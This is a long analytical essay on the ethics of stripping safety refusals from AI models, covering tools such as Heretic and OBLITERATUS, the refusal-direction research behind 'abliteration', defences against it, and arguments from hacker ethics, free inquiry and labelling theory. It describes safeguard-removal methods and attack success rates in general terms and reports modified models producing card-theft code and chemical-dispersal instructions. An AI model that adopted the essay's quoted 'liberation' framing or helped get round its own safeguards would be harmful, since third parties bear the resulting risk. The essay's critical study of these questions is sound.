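Skill explains why a person is respected, but it doesn't justify the work. Under Levy's rule, hackers should ignore a person's age and qualifications because these are irrelevant to how well someone programs. The rule does not extend to ignoring what the program does to other people. Similarly, whether to hand out copies of a lockpick is a separate question from how well it works. Heretic has also weakened the link between skill and standing, since a beginner can now get in minutes a result that once took an expert.

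### Breaking the chains

OBLITERATUS, a toolkit by a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Prompter, presents safeguard removal as liberation. Its tagline is "Break the chains. Free the mind. Keep the brain." *The Persuasion Architecture of OBLITERATUS*, the analysis on austegard.com from which this quotation is taken, identifies six layers of persuasion, including the liberation metaphor, academic language and a leaderboard that rewards taking part. Muninn, an AI assistant built on Claude, wrote the analysis. Its finding of manipulation is unsurprising, because Oskar Austegard, who edited the piece, had asked Muninn to study the toolkit as a psychologist would study a skilled manipulator.

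The toolkit's own wording supports the first of these. Besides the tagline, one stage of its process is named "REBIRTH", a word with no technical purpose. Muninn reads the toolkit's political claim, "Model behavior should be decided by the people who deploy them", as equating developers' safety decisions with authoritarianism. The wording gives less support to this reading, because the claim is only about who should decide. It may be wrong, but it is an ordinary political opinion that many people who have never heard of the toolkit would share.

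Muninn also objects that the publicity never considers who gets hurt when models stop refusing requests. None of the phrases it quotes mentions these people, but a critic chose the phrases, so they may not be representative. The leaderboard invites users to think of themselves as "co-authoring the science", which Muninn sees as a way of spreading responsibility until nobody feels any. This is plausible, but Muninn offers no evidence of how users feel.

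Exaggeration is easier to establish than manipulation. Muninn calls the toolkit "real research" and says its mathematics is sound, but it counted 812 tests, not the 837 stated in the documentation, and found that one dramatically named feature did no real analysis. Programmers on a discussion forum were less impressed. One, mapontosevenths, called it "pretty standard stuff with some hype on top", and another, D-Machine, suspected that many of the new methods were untested and might leave a model badly broken. Both criticized the workmanship and the hype, as one would expect from Levy's fourth rule.

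A deeper problem with the liberation metaphor is that the "freed" model loses the ability to refuse. According to austegard.com, the toolkit counts an answer as a refusal even when the model complies but adds a warning such as "this is illegal", so a freed model is one that doesn't voice reservations either. Kerns argues in *The No* that something unable to refuse cannot meaningfully consent. The objection to the metaphor doesn't depend on models being able to consent. If a model has no mind, there is nothing to free, and if it has one, making it unable to say no is a strange way to free it. The slogan makes more sense if it refers to the user's mind, but then it is only a more exciting way of saying that people should control their own machines.

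### Excuse or rival morality

The same statement about freedom could be an appeal to higher loyalties or a sincere rejection of the rule, so evidence for either has to come from what people do. Useful evidence would include whether they held these values before they needed a justification, whether they have given anything up for them, and whether they follow them when it is inconvenient.

The hacker ethic is much older than the models, but its age is weak evidence that it motivated any particular maker, because people can easily adopt an old and admired set of values afterward to justify their work. Hartford's essay and Weidmann's interviews cannot establish whether the ethic motivated the work they defend, since both came after it.

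Zimmermann took a large personal risk for his principles. The FBI investigated him for years over PGP, and he could have gone to prison, although the government eventually dropped the case without explaining why. No one appears to have been prosecuted for removing safeguards from AI models. Weidmann did put his own name to a tool that politicians were describing in criminal terms, and he gave it away. Hartford also gives models away under his own name, but donations and venture capital fund his work. Abliteration makes money by acting on its principles. Payment doesn't prove insincerity, any more than hardship proves that a cause is just, but when a belief has only ever been profitable, it is hard to tell whether the person who professes it is sincere.

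The most revealing evidence of a value is whether people apply it against their own interests. Levy applied the value of free information to hackers themselves when he told Baumgärtel that he respected political activists such as Anonymous, but that hacking a news site because of what it publishes is censorship. Heretic's licence similarly gives the same rights to AI developers who want to study the tool and build safeguards that resist it. OBLITERATUS is less consistent, because the project is devoted to user control but its hosted version sends usage data to its makers unless users turn this off, rather than asking them first. The data leave out prompts and identities, and the documentation discloses the practice.

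Weidmann therefore looks more like a believer in a rival morality than like someone making excuses. Hartford's concession about public chatbots makes him harder to place. Most makers have written a few lines or nothing, so there is no way to tell which they are. Studies of hacker culture are of limited help. *Biella Coleman's "Coding Freedom"*, a Linux Magazine review of her book, objects that she records what hackers say should happen and rarely checks whether it does.

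### From one machine to everyone's

Even a sincere believer in the hacker ethic needs a further argument for publishing a modified model. Stallman's first two freedoms, to run a program and to change it, give each user control of their own computing. The other two allow people to share copies, so that groups can control a program together. Stallman explicitly treats sharing as a choice, and holds that someone who changes a program and uses it privately misses an opportunity to do good but does no wrong. A maker who kept a modified model private would still be faithful to the ethic, so the ethic does not oblige anyone to publish.

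Makers can reply that a freedom only experts can use is no freedom for most people. The GNU Project's *Freedom or Power?* notes that few people program regularly, while most of humanity uses software, and argues that "a choice of masters is not freedom". On this view, dissatisfied users need more than the option to switch to another company's model or the theoretical chance to learn to alter one. Few drivers can repair a car, but they benefit from the right to repair it because they can take it to a mechanic, and people who publish modified models play the mechanic's role for users who can't modify one themselves.

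This reply refutes the idea that private modification is all anyone could reasonably want. But a mechanic works on one customer's car and can turn away a customer who wants the brakes removed, while someone who publishes a modified model can't control who uses it. The reply shows that ordinary people need some access to help, but not that everyone should have a model with every refusal removed.

The people who bear the risk often have no part in the choice. Akerman reports that a modified Google model gave the *Financial Times* code for stealing credit card details and instructions for dispersing chemical agents indoors. The cardholders and the people in the building would not have downloaded the model. Wright reports that Abliteration launched its cheaper model in October 2026, in a week when website owners were hurrying to fix two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about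 seven in ten websites. Wright does not say that anyone used the model to attack those sites. If someone had, the harm would have fallen on the website owners, and the company and its customer might have lost nothing.

Defenders of publication can point out that PGP also put other people at risk, because criminals can encrypt their messages too. This is their best precedent, and few people would now want to give up the encryption that protects their banking. But most uses of encryption protect the user without harming anybody, whereas attack code written by a model is useful mainly against someone else's computer. Hartford's principle that a computer should do what its owner wants protects the victim of a break-in at least as well as the owner of the model.

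The maker must therefore also argue that publishing a modified model helps people who cannot modify one themselves more than it endangers people who never asked for it. That is easy to believe of a small model that writes gory fiction and mediocre code, but much harder to believe of one as capable as GLM-5.3.

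## The appeal to free inquiry

Some people defend modified models as protecting everyone's freedom to find things out. In a forum discussion soon after Heretic came out in late 2025, one programmer objected that guardrails cannot violate free speech, because an AI model is not a person and has no such right. Another replied that "Freedom of speech is just as much about the freedom to listen", so the rights that matter belong to the people asking the questions.

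Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People have a right to seek information.
2. Wanting to know how something harmful works is different from wanting to do it.
3. A model that refuses to answer restricts what people may learn.
4. Therefore, removing a model's refusals serves free inquiry.

The fact that removing safeguards serves inquiry does little to justify it, since experimenting on patients without telling them would also serve inquiry. People who remove safeguards also need to argue that the knowledge gained is worth the risk to others, and how plausible that is depends on what they do with the model.

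### A right to seek, and a right to be answered

Philosophers broadly accept a right like the one in the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that forcibly restricting what people tell each other is hard to justify because people have significant interests in both speaking and listening. International law recognizes the right too. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025) notes that Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers seeking, receiving and sharing information in any medium and across borders.

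However, the covenant puts the duties on states, so these rights mainly protect people from governments. A chemistry teacher who won't tell a stranger how to make an explosive doesn't violate anyone's right to seek information, but a government that arrests people for reading chemistry books does. A developer that trains a model to refuse is more like the teacher. The comparison doesn't hold where the state is responsible for the refusals, as it is when Chinese models decline to discuss politics.

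American civil liberties groups also direct the argument at governments. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in a court case about chatbots that their output involves users' right to receive information, and warned that without this protection a government could ban chatbots that criticize it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) compares a government-controlled model to a Soviet library whose books the state can rewrite quickly and silently. Both arguments would be strong if a legislature tried to ban modified models, but they don't show that Google wrongs anyone by training Gemma to refuse, or that anyone ought to publish a version that doesn't.

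Even when invoked against a government, the right to information may not always support leaving AI alone. In the Blog of the APA's *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown imagines a law against selling chatbots that fail safety tests, for example by giving detailed instructions for building weapons. If the right means that governments should let people look for whatever they want, this law violates it. But citizens also have an interest in other citizens being well informed, so the right might instead require governments to step in. Brown does not choose between the two readings. The second fits rules about conspiracy theories or political bias better than rules about weapons, since accurate instructions don't leave anyone misinformed. A rule about weapons has to be justified by preventing harm, which Brown accepts may outweigh the right.

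The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) applies the right to companies more directly. The Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found that refusals come in many forms that may confuse users. It called for more transparency and for AI companies to examine how their models affect people's rights. A developer could address much of that complaint by telling users clearly when a model is refusing and why, without making the model answer everything.

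The third premise is only partly true, because a refusal usually leaves other routes to the information open. But it becomes more plausible as people rely more on AI. TechFreedom cites a survey in which 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, used AI to find information. Someone with no library nearby and no expert to ask loses more from a refusal than a professor does.

### Knowing and doing

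The second premise is plainly true. Historians study massacres, and crime writers research poisons. A programmer in the Heretic discussion pointed out that a parent may need to understand how strangers talk children into harming themselves to protect a child from it. Requests that developers label harmful can even serve free inquiry. A list of "harmful" test requests that came up in the same discussion includes a request for a tool to get around government censorship and surveillance.

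However, a model cannot detect its user's intentions, and newer models make the difference between knowing and doing less clear. Asking how ransomware spreads teaches a person something, but having a model write working ransomware may not. When GLM-5.3 builds a complete cyberattack, its user gets a weapon without necessarily understanding how it works. Free inquiry therefore justifies explanations much better than it justifies finished tools, and removing refusals in general makes both available.

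### From the bookshelf to the coach

The classic arguments about dangerous knowledge mostly concern books, speeches and scientific papers. A book gives every reader the same text, while a model answers follow-up questions, adapts to what the user already knows and helps when something goes wrong.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that nobody should silence an opinion, because it may be true or partly true, and because even a false opinion makes people work out why they disagree with it. This argument protects a model's answer on whether terrorism is ever justified, but it does little to protect instructions for making a nerve agent, because no debate requires them.

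Mill also set a limit. People should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who delivers it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house, because there it leads directly to violence. A book falls within the limit, since its author doesn't know who is reading it or why. A conversation with a model is harder to classify. Most users are calm and alone, unlike a mob. But if a user has announced a plan to attack somebody, an answer that improves the plan and praises it is close to the speech outside the dealer's house. A model with its refusals intact will at least sometimes decline after such an announcement, while a modified one will usually help anyway.

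A less famous passage in *On Liberty*, about the sale of poisons, fits modified models better. Mill opposed a ban because poisons have useful purposes. He also opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He was willing to require warning labels and a register in which sellers recorded each buyer's name, address and stated purpose. Mill would therefore probably have let people supply modified models but expected suppliers to know who their customers were. He also thought people should be free to advise each other about anything they are allowed to do. That would cover a model's frank answers about risks to the user's own health, but not advice on committing fraud.

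The philosopher Philip Kitcher is more willing to say that some inquiry is wrong. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he considers research into whether people of one race or sex are naturally less able than others. In a prejudiced society, people would exaggerate any evidence of inferiority and mostly ignore evidence against it, so the research would probably hurt people who were already disadvantaged. Kitcher concludes that no right to free inquiry overrides those people's chance to live as they choose, and that researchers may have a duty not to pursue such questions. He still opposes a ban, partly because it would convince many people that the authorities were hiding an unwelcome truth.

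Kitcher was writing about harm from beliefs, so his argument must be extended somewhat to cover harm from instructions. His concern with who bears the harm of inquiry still applies. When a modified model helps a curious person, that person benefits, but when it helps a scammer, someone else is harmed. A system that coaches its users makes this problem worse than a book does, because it also helps people who lack the skill to use the book. Kitcher also thought that a society's research should match what well-informed representatives of everyone affected would agree to. Neither the AI companies that write refusals nor the makers of modified models who remove them meet that standard.

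Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the ways true information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which facts matter. It can exist even when all the facts are public, because someone planning harm would otherwise have to search through many useless ideas to find a good one. A library holds plenty of dangerous data but gives a would-be attacker little help with that search, whereas a model does much of it when it compares several methods, recommends one and explains why the last attempt failed.

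Bostrom did not think that identifying a hazard was enough to justify suppressing information, which may also do a great deal of good. His categories suggest a middle course, in which a model explains how a pathogen causes disease but doesn't help anyone choose or improve one. Developers can try to train models to stop there, but they often get it wrong, as needless refusals of biology questions show.

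### What researchers need

The argument from research rests on the claim that some safety work needs models that do not refuse. This is narrower than claiming a general right to information, and it is clearly correct. A model that refuses can look less capable than it is, so testers who want to know what it could do for an attacker have to get past its refusals. Anthropic did this with GLM-5.3. Wright quotes the company's conclusion that governments and others will probably use such models "to cause real-world harm", so removing the safeguards produced evidence for people who want to restrict the models.

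Researchers also study safeguard removal to prevent it. Voss (2026), in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*, describes a defence that three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed for already trained models. In their tests on Llama 3, it cut the success rate of a standard removal technique from 85% to 1.8%. It worked less well against Heretic, whose success rate fell from 88.7% to 18%. The researchers had to attack models to learn this. Because Heretic is public, they could also test their defence against a tool that hobbyists use.

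Modified models can also help build detectors. A company that wants to filter scam messages needs many examples, which ordinary models may refuse to write. *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* advertises a service that generates such examples in bulk. SC Media reports that some firms' security teams find modified models valuable for advanced simulated attacks, while others prefer to train existing models for the purpose.

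Hardly any of this research requires someone else to publish a finished modified model, because researchers can alter their own copies, as Anthropic did. The clearest exceptions are studies of the published modified models themselves, such as Sokhansanj's.

### Experimenting, publishing and selling

A person who has learned how to remove a model's refusals can keep experimenting privately, publish the finding, release a modified model, or sell access to one. The appeal to free inquiry justifies private experiments most easily and selling access least easily.

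The work behind abliteration is a good example of the first two. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open models and found that one feature of a model's internal activity largely determined whether it refused. The mechanism had been poorly understood, so the study addressed a real scientific question, and the researchers' private experiments on their own copies of the models put hardly anyone at risk.

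Publishing the result was a harder decision, because it made safeguard removal easier for everybody. Arditi and colleagues argued that people could already remove a model's refusals by training it further, so their method did not greatly change the risk of releasing open models. That was reasonable in 2024, when open models were much weaker. Developers also learned from the paper how fragile their safeguards were, which they needed to know to build better ones. But others used the finding to build tools that people can use without understanding it.

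Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that Arditi had mixed feelings about what followed. Those feelings need not contradict each other, since a scientist can be glad to have published a finding and still be uneasy about what others do with it.

Someone who releases a finished modified model adds much less to knowledge than Arditi's team did. Another altered version of a Qwen model teaches scientists very little. It saves researchers some time and computing, but it saves everyone else the same amount, including people with no interest in research.

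Selling access is even further from inquiry, because customers who can't inspect a model can't study how its refusals work. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, points out for the Combating Terrorism Center that a company running an online service keeps control of the model and can see who is using it. This makes the service safer than publication in one respect, but only if the company acts on what it sees and uses that control.

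Mill thought that sellers of poison could be required to record each buyer's name. Abliteration seems to make little use of this kind of precaution. In September 2026 it presented itself as a service for defenders, but SC Media reported that it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. On its website, it invites visitors to try the model for free and promises to retain nothing by default. Security teams testing their own networks have good reasons to want that privacy, but so do criminals.

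The company does offer some controls, under the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." Customers can write their own rules about which requests the model should refuse and keep a log of its decisions. These controls could help a bank supervise its employees, but they don't protect against a customer with bad intentions, because that customer writes the rules. SC Media adds that the company is working on measures to prevent violence.

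The company's critics include Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert who told TechCrunch that modified models were like "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. Chris McGuire, of the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, was alarmed that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation, Wright reports. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) was more even-handed, judging that the service helps security teams but creates new risks of misuse. George Kurtz's opinion deserves some weight, because Kurtz runs the security company CrowdStrike and so speaks for the kind of defender that Abliteration says it serves. He told Stokel-Walker that modified models were "certainly problematic". (CrowdStrike also earns its money from customers who fear attacks.)

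None of these critics shows that the service is useless to defenders. But Abliteration does little to check whether the customers who say they are defenders really are, and that is the weakness in its case.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced a similar dispute in 2011 and 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, although the virus rarely passed between people. In December 2011 an American government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Under its proposal, researchers with a legitimate need would get the full papers separately.

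Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments during the debate. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured eventually publishing both papers in full, because countries where the virus was circulating needed to know which mutations to look for and nobody had found a practical way to decide who should receive the full papers. The advisory board then examined revised versions and changed its mind, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. Scientists still disagree about whether anyone should make such viruses.

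The outcome supports publishing findings like Arditi's, but it is a much weaker precedent for publishing ready-made models. Making the virus described in the flu papers still required a specialized laboratory and great skill, and the journals did not supply samples. A modified model is more like a sample than a paper because it comes ready to use, although most modified models are far less dangerous than a flu virus. Outside experts also spent months weighing the papers' risks, whereas a maker can release a modified model within hours of the original without consulting anyone.

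### Who would be left out

The dispute over the flu papers also shows why many people distrust the compromise of giving modified models only to approved researchers. Approval tends to favour people with well-known employers. The 2024 paper on refusal lists Arditi as "Independent", although most of the co-authors were affiliated with a university or company. Foreign researchers have reason to worry too, since the US government's order on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shut out foreign nationals whatever their purpose.

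Morlock Elloi (2026) puts the objection more aggressively in *Censorship 2.0*. Elloi acknowledges other motives but argues that official talk of "safety" and "responsible deployment" often serves to keep the most advanced AI inside licensed, wealthy and easily monitored institutions. This is largely condemning the condemners, and it doesn't show that the dangers are imaginary. But excluding capable outsiders would be a real loss even if everyone involved meant well.

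For open-weight models the loss is smaller than it first appears, because independent researchers can alter a small model at home without anyone's approval. Modifying one of the largest models, such as GLM-5.3, is a trivial expense for a company, but a student in a poor country might not be able to afford it, and might never get to study a modified version unless someone else publishes one. Running that version would also cost money, so published copies probably help few such students.

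Suppliers could also check people without asking where they work. They could ask for a name, a short project description and an example of past work, and treat a student in Lagos the same as a professor in Boston. Some applicants would lie. Keeping records would deter others who have good reasons for secrecy, such as a dissident who wants help getting around censorship. And if one approved person leaked a downloadable model, the checks would be useless. A company that sells access through its own servers avoids this leak because its customers never receive the model. Independent researchers would also need a safe harbour, which is an assurance that developers won't sue or ban them.

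## What being called deviant does to a community

Excuses and principles may explain why people start removing safeguards from AI models. According to labelling theory, publicly calling them rule-breakers can then lead them to break the rule more often. If the theory is true of people who remove safeguards, condemning them could lead to more modified models, even if they deserve it.

### How a label could cause more rule-breaking

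The American sociologist Edwin Lemert set out the central idea in 1951, and Howard Becker developed it in *Outsiders* (1963). With a teenager as the example, it has five steps:

1. The teenager steals something from a shop, perhaps on a dare. The theory does not try to explain this first offence.
2. The shop calls the police, and a court declares the teenager a delinquent.
3. Teachers start to expect trouble, friends' parents keep their children away, and employers hire someone else.
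4. The teenager comes to think "I'm a thief", and spends more time with others who have the same reputation.
5. The teenager steals again, and more often. Lemert's term for offending that grows out of other people's reaction is secondary deviation.

Sociologists disagree about the fourth step. Bouffard and Piquero (2010) explain in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending* that some think the label changes how people see themselves, but Lemert thought labelled people reoffend to cope with problems the reaction has caused. On his account, a teenager whom nobody will hire may steal for money without feeling like a thief. Someone testing the theory on makers would therefore have to look for lost jobs and friendships as well as a deviant identity.

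Becker argued that an act becomes deviant because some group makes a rule against it and applies the rule to somebody. The same act can therefore ruin one person's reputation but not another's.

The theory is hard to test by tracking what happens to offenders. Courts may punish the teenagers who were most likely to reoffend anyway, and police may catch known delinquents more often because they watch them more closely. Random assignment solves the first problem, and asking young people what they have done helps with the second.

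### When courts let teenagers go

Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2010), in *Formal System Processing of Juveniles*, combined 29 trials involving 7,304 young people. In each trial, researchers assigned some of the participants to the juvenile justice system and the others to an alternative, either release or a diversion programme such as counselling. Nearly all the assignments were random. In the table, an effect is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and a negative number means the young people who went through the system offended more.

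| Measure | Trials | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended, first follow-up | 27 | −0.11 | −0.24 to 0.02 |
| Share who reoffended, longest follow-up | 27 | −0.15 | −0.27 to −0.04 |
| Number of offences | 7 | −0.23 | −0.41 to −0.06 |
| Seriousness of offences | 9 | −0.14 | −0.33 to 0.05 |
| Offences that young people admitted | 5 | −0.15 | −0.40 to 0.10 |

The effects are small. If 40% of the teenagers outside the system reoffended, an effect of −0.15 would mean that about 47% of those inside it did. But all five averages are in the same direction, and none supports the common belief that a court appearance scares teenagers into behaving.

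The trials are much weaker evidence for labelling theory than against deterrence. When the alternative was a programme with services, the effect was −0.16, but the services may have helped. Simple release is a cleaner test, because the main difference is then whether the teenager goes through the system, and in those trials the effect was only −0.04. Neither figure differs reliably from zero.

The results for different kinds of offender also fit the theory badly. A label should matter most to someone who has never had one, yet in the three trials limited to first-time offenders, going through the system seemed to reduce offending (0.31, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.73). It increased offending most in trials where more than two-thirds of the young people already had a record (−0.29), and another court appearance would have revealed little new about them. Petrosino and colleagues mention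 another possible mechanism, that the system brings young offenders together and they influence each other.

The figures for admitted offences make it less likely that police had merely watched one group more closely, but they come from only five trials and the interval is wide. Researchers at Michigan State University, who had developed their own diversion programme, ran 12 of the 27 trials that reported how many young people reoffended. The average effect was −0.20 in their trials and −0.03 in the other 15.

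### Shaming that expels and shaming that takes back

In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that disapproval can reduce or increase offending, depending on how people express it. Stigmatizing shaming condemns the person along with the act, as when a parent says "You're a liar." Reintegrative shaming condemns the act but makes clear that the person still belongs, as when a parent says "That was a lie, and I expect better from you." Braithwaite expected reintegrative shaming to work best among people who depend on one another.

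Researchers tested the idea in Canberra between 1995 and 2000. They took offenders who had admitted responsibility and randomly assigned them either to court or to a conference with relatives, friends and the victim, if there was one. *Twelve experiments in restorative justice* (Sherman, Strang and colleagues, 2015) describes how a trained police officer asked everyone what had happened, whom it had affected, and what the offender should do to repair the harm. A conference typically lasted one to three hours.

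For drink-drivers, court nearly always meant a conviction, a fine, a suspended licence and their name in the local newspaper. Those who went to a conference instead brought five supporters and got no criminal record if they complied.

| Offence | Cases assigned | Offending after a conference, compared with court |
|---|---|---|
| Violence (offenders under 30) | 100 | 38 fewer crimes a year per 100 offenders |
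| Property crime (under 18) | 173 | No significant difference |
| Shoplifting (under 18) | 113 | No significant difference |
| Drink-driving (any age) | 900 | 6 more crimes a year per 100 offenders |

The figure for violence comes from *Recidivism Patterns in the Canberra Reintegrative Shaming Experiments (RISE)* (Sherman, Strang and Woods, 2000). The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions summary, *Canberra Reintegrative Shaming Experiments*, confirms that this result was statistically significant and that the results for property crime and shoplifting were not.

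The largest trial, on drink-driving, went against the theory. Evidence-Based Policing Matrix's *Individuals* gives a plausible explanation unrelated to shame. Only the courts suspended licences, so more of the conference group could legally drive. The difference also appeared only in the first year. Tyler, Sherman and colleagues (2007), in *Reintegrative Shaming, Procedural Justice, and Recidivism*, followed the same 900 drivers for four years and found that conferences neither raised nor lowered reoffending overall.

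They also found that drivers who felt fairly treated and still accepted were less likely to reoffend, whether they had gone to court or to a conference. This supports Braithwaite's mechanism only weakly, because nobody can randomly assign people to feel accepted. Drivers who already respected the law may have viewed their treatment more favorably, whatever it was.

Braithwaite had to revise the theory after another finding. He had placed stigmatizing and reintegrative shaming at opposite ends of one scale, but offenders who went to conferences reported more reintegrative shaming than those who went to court and also felt more disapproved of. He and his colleagues then treated the two as separate dimensions, since a person can feel both at once. A critic who condemns only the act may therefore still leave someone feeling condemned as a person.

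Sherman and colleagues found no overall difference in reoffending between the Canberra groups after 15 years. When the researchers interviewed offenders again after ten years, those who had gone to conferences were much happier with how their cases had been handled, but not much more ashamed of what they had done. Many offenders could not be reached or barely remembered the case.

British trials that followed Canberra also found less reoffending over two years. This is hard to explain by the absence of a label, because in Britain the conferences were added to the ordinary criminal process. Something about the meeting itself must have helped. Sherman and colleagues think it was the victim's presence, because offenders feel more remorse when they hear from someone they have hurt. Repeat offending fell in nine of the ten trials that had a personal victim.

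Publishing a modified model is more like drink-driving than assault in that it puts strangers at risk and there is usually no particular person for the maker to face. A respectful conversation with a maker may therefore achieve less than the results for violent offenders suggest.

### When punishment provokes defiance

Lawrence Sherman, who helped run the Canberra trials, had already tried to explain why punishment deters some people and provokes others. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, argued that people who think a punishment unjust may refuse to admit their shame and take a "defiant pride" in offending again. Defiance requires four conditions:

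- The offender thinks the punishment is unfair.
- The offender has weak ties to the community that imposes it.
- The offender feels that it condemns them as a person.
- The offender refuses to acknowledge the shame it causes.

The theory predicts different results when only some of these conditions hold. For a punishment that the offender considers unfair, Bouffard and Piquero summarize the predictions as follows.

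| | Accepts the shame | Denies the shame |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ties | Offends less | No effect |
| Weak ties | No effect, or offends less | Offends more, if the punishment also stigmatizes |

Bouffard and Piquero tested these predictions on 212 men born in Philadelphia in 1945 who had all had some contact with the police, and called the support they found "promising". But the men described their first encounter with the police in interviews years later, and someone with a long record may well remember it as unfair. The measure of denied shame was also crude. It counted men who said they had no fears afterward about things like the reaction of family or employers, and some of those men may have felt no shame.

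Braithwaite (2018) goes further, arguing that under most conditions the defiance that punishment provokes outweighs its deterrent effect. The trials with teenagers give this only modest support, because going through the system made little difference compared with simple release.

Makers probably meet some of Sherman's conditions. Weidmann called refusals censorship, so he would presumably have thought it unfair to be punished for removing them. The condition about weak ties is harder to judge because it depends on which community punishes them. A hobbyist with a good job and a respected Hugging Face account has a lot to lose in those circles, but may not care what a member of Congress thinks. Criticism from another programmer should therefore be more likely to restrain a maker than the same criticism from a politician.

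The last condition, like neutralization, is hard to check because sincere belief and hidden shame can look exactly alike. A maker who publishes more after being criticized could be acting out of defiance, or could be a committed person who would have published more anyway.

### Hackers who like the name

Labelling theory does not easily explain the 54 Israeli hackers whom Turgeman-Goldschmidt interviewed in the late 1990s. By then people often used "hacker" as an accusation, but the interviewees did not try to shed the name. Turgeman-Goldschmidt calls them "positive deviants", meaning that they believed they departed from ordinary standards by being better than other people. One compared hackers to ants that leave the trail and find new paths for everyone else.

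Other people often agreed. The sixteen-year-old who attacked the websites of Israel's enemies said his return to school after the newspapers covered the story "was like a party". A leading computer company then gave him an after-school job. A judge saw another hacker's offence as a talented boy's prank and did not punish him. By the time of the interview, that hacker owned a successful security company. When a young Israeli known as the Analyzer broke into Pentagon computers, the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called him superb. The Analyzer later helped found a security company.

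The hackers therefore gained admirers and careers, the opposite of the third and fourth steps of labelling theory, in which people lose ties and think less of themselves. Some had even wanted to become hackers because of the name's prestige. If the makers of modified models are similar, public alarm about a model could raise its maker's standing among other enthusiasts, because the alarm confirms that the model works.

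But about three-quarters of this group had above-average incomes, and few had a criminal record, so most had never faced the formal labeling that Lemert and Becker had in mind. People with money and marketable skills can often ignore a bad reputation.

Turgeman-Goldschmidt found signs that early, informal labels matter. Hackers who remembered being wild and gifted children reported more offences, of more kinds, than those who remembered behaving well. But these memories may be unreliable. One man presented himself as a lifelong rebel who disliked doing anything he had to do, although he had finished school and a scriptwriting course and served as an army officer. People choose memories that fit the person they think they are, so a maker's story of always having been an outsider would also be weak evidence.

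### What a name like Heretic can show

Weidmann's choice of the name Heretic suggests that he expected disapproval and did not mind it. A heretic rejects a church's doctrine, so the name also implies that AI companies have a doctrine, which is a form of condemning the condemners. But makers may choose names that allude to heresy, schism or piracy for at least three reasons: to adopt a stigma that others imposed, to joke, or to attract attention to a product.

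If makers adopt a stigma in response to condemnation, those who had used a plain name should switch to a defiant one after being condemned, and keep describing themselves that way even where they have nothing to promote. Weidmann released Heretic in late 2025, months before members of the House of Representatives saw modified models demonstrated in April 2026, so their alarm cannot have prompted the tool's name. He may still have been responding to earlier disapproval, since journalists had been criticizing "uncensored" models since at least 2023.

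If the name is a joke, its maker probably gives harmless software equally playful names and would readily give this one up. If it is marketing, the maker would choose names that attract downloads and use a blander one for corporate customers. A researcher could test the marketing value by publishing the same harmless program under two names and comparing downloads. All three readings could be true of one person.

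Labels on individual models are even less informative. Thousands of models on Hugging Face carry tags such as "heretic" or "abliterated", but someone who adds "heretic" may just be recording which tool they used. Other makers have chosen names that don't suggest deviance. Hartford's models are called Dolphin, and Perplexity's R1 1776 is apparently named for the year of American independence, a rebellion most of its customers admire.

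### The same word, different reputations

R1 1776 is a useful comparison because Perplexity, an established company, made it by removing refusals from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and published it for anyone to download. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that experts identified about 300 topics that are censored in China. Perplexity collected 40,000 questions on those topics, wrote factual answers and trained the model on them. In a test, the original model censored about 85% of sensitive questions, while the altered version censored none and did almost as well as before on language and mathematics.

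The article called the work "a positive effort to customize a model to reflect the user's values". Hartford had defended his own models in almost the same terms two years earlier. One publication's verdict doesn't prove how everyone reacted, but it shows that "uncensored" can be a compliment in a respectable setting.

Hartford's reputation depended on who was judging. 404 Media published a highly critical report on his models in 2023 because Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, had just given him a grant. Hartford told the reporter that the firm paid for the computing to finish Dolphin and had no control over the project. Its only condition was that it could decide whether he should thank it publicly. It also planned a networking dinner for grant recipients, hoping they might start companies.

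Labelling theory predicts that a condemned person will lose such connections, but Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, was gaining them. He also denied opposing safeguards. "I do not oppose alignment," he told 404 Media, using the technical term for training a model to follow particular values. He wanted each organization that runs a service to choose those values itself.

Representative Andy Ogles gave makers a much worse label when he spoke of a black market. NPR corrected him in a report carried by WYSU. The correction matters because buyers and sellers on a black market know they are breaking the law and hide, while most makers work in the open.

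Kerns also compares Heretic with apps that provide an artificial friend or partner. Users praise these apps for never judging or rejecting anyone, and Kerns argues that the industry sells this lack of refusal as a feature, while people call it a crisis in Heretic. The essay gives no evidence about how often such apps refuse dangerous requests, so they may be less like Heretic than it suggests.

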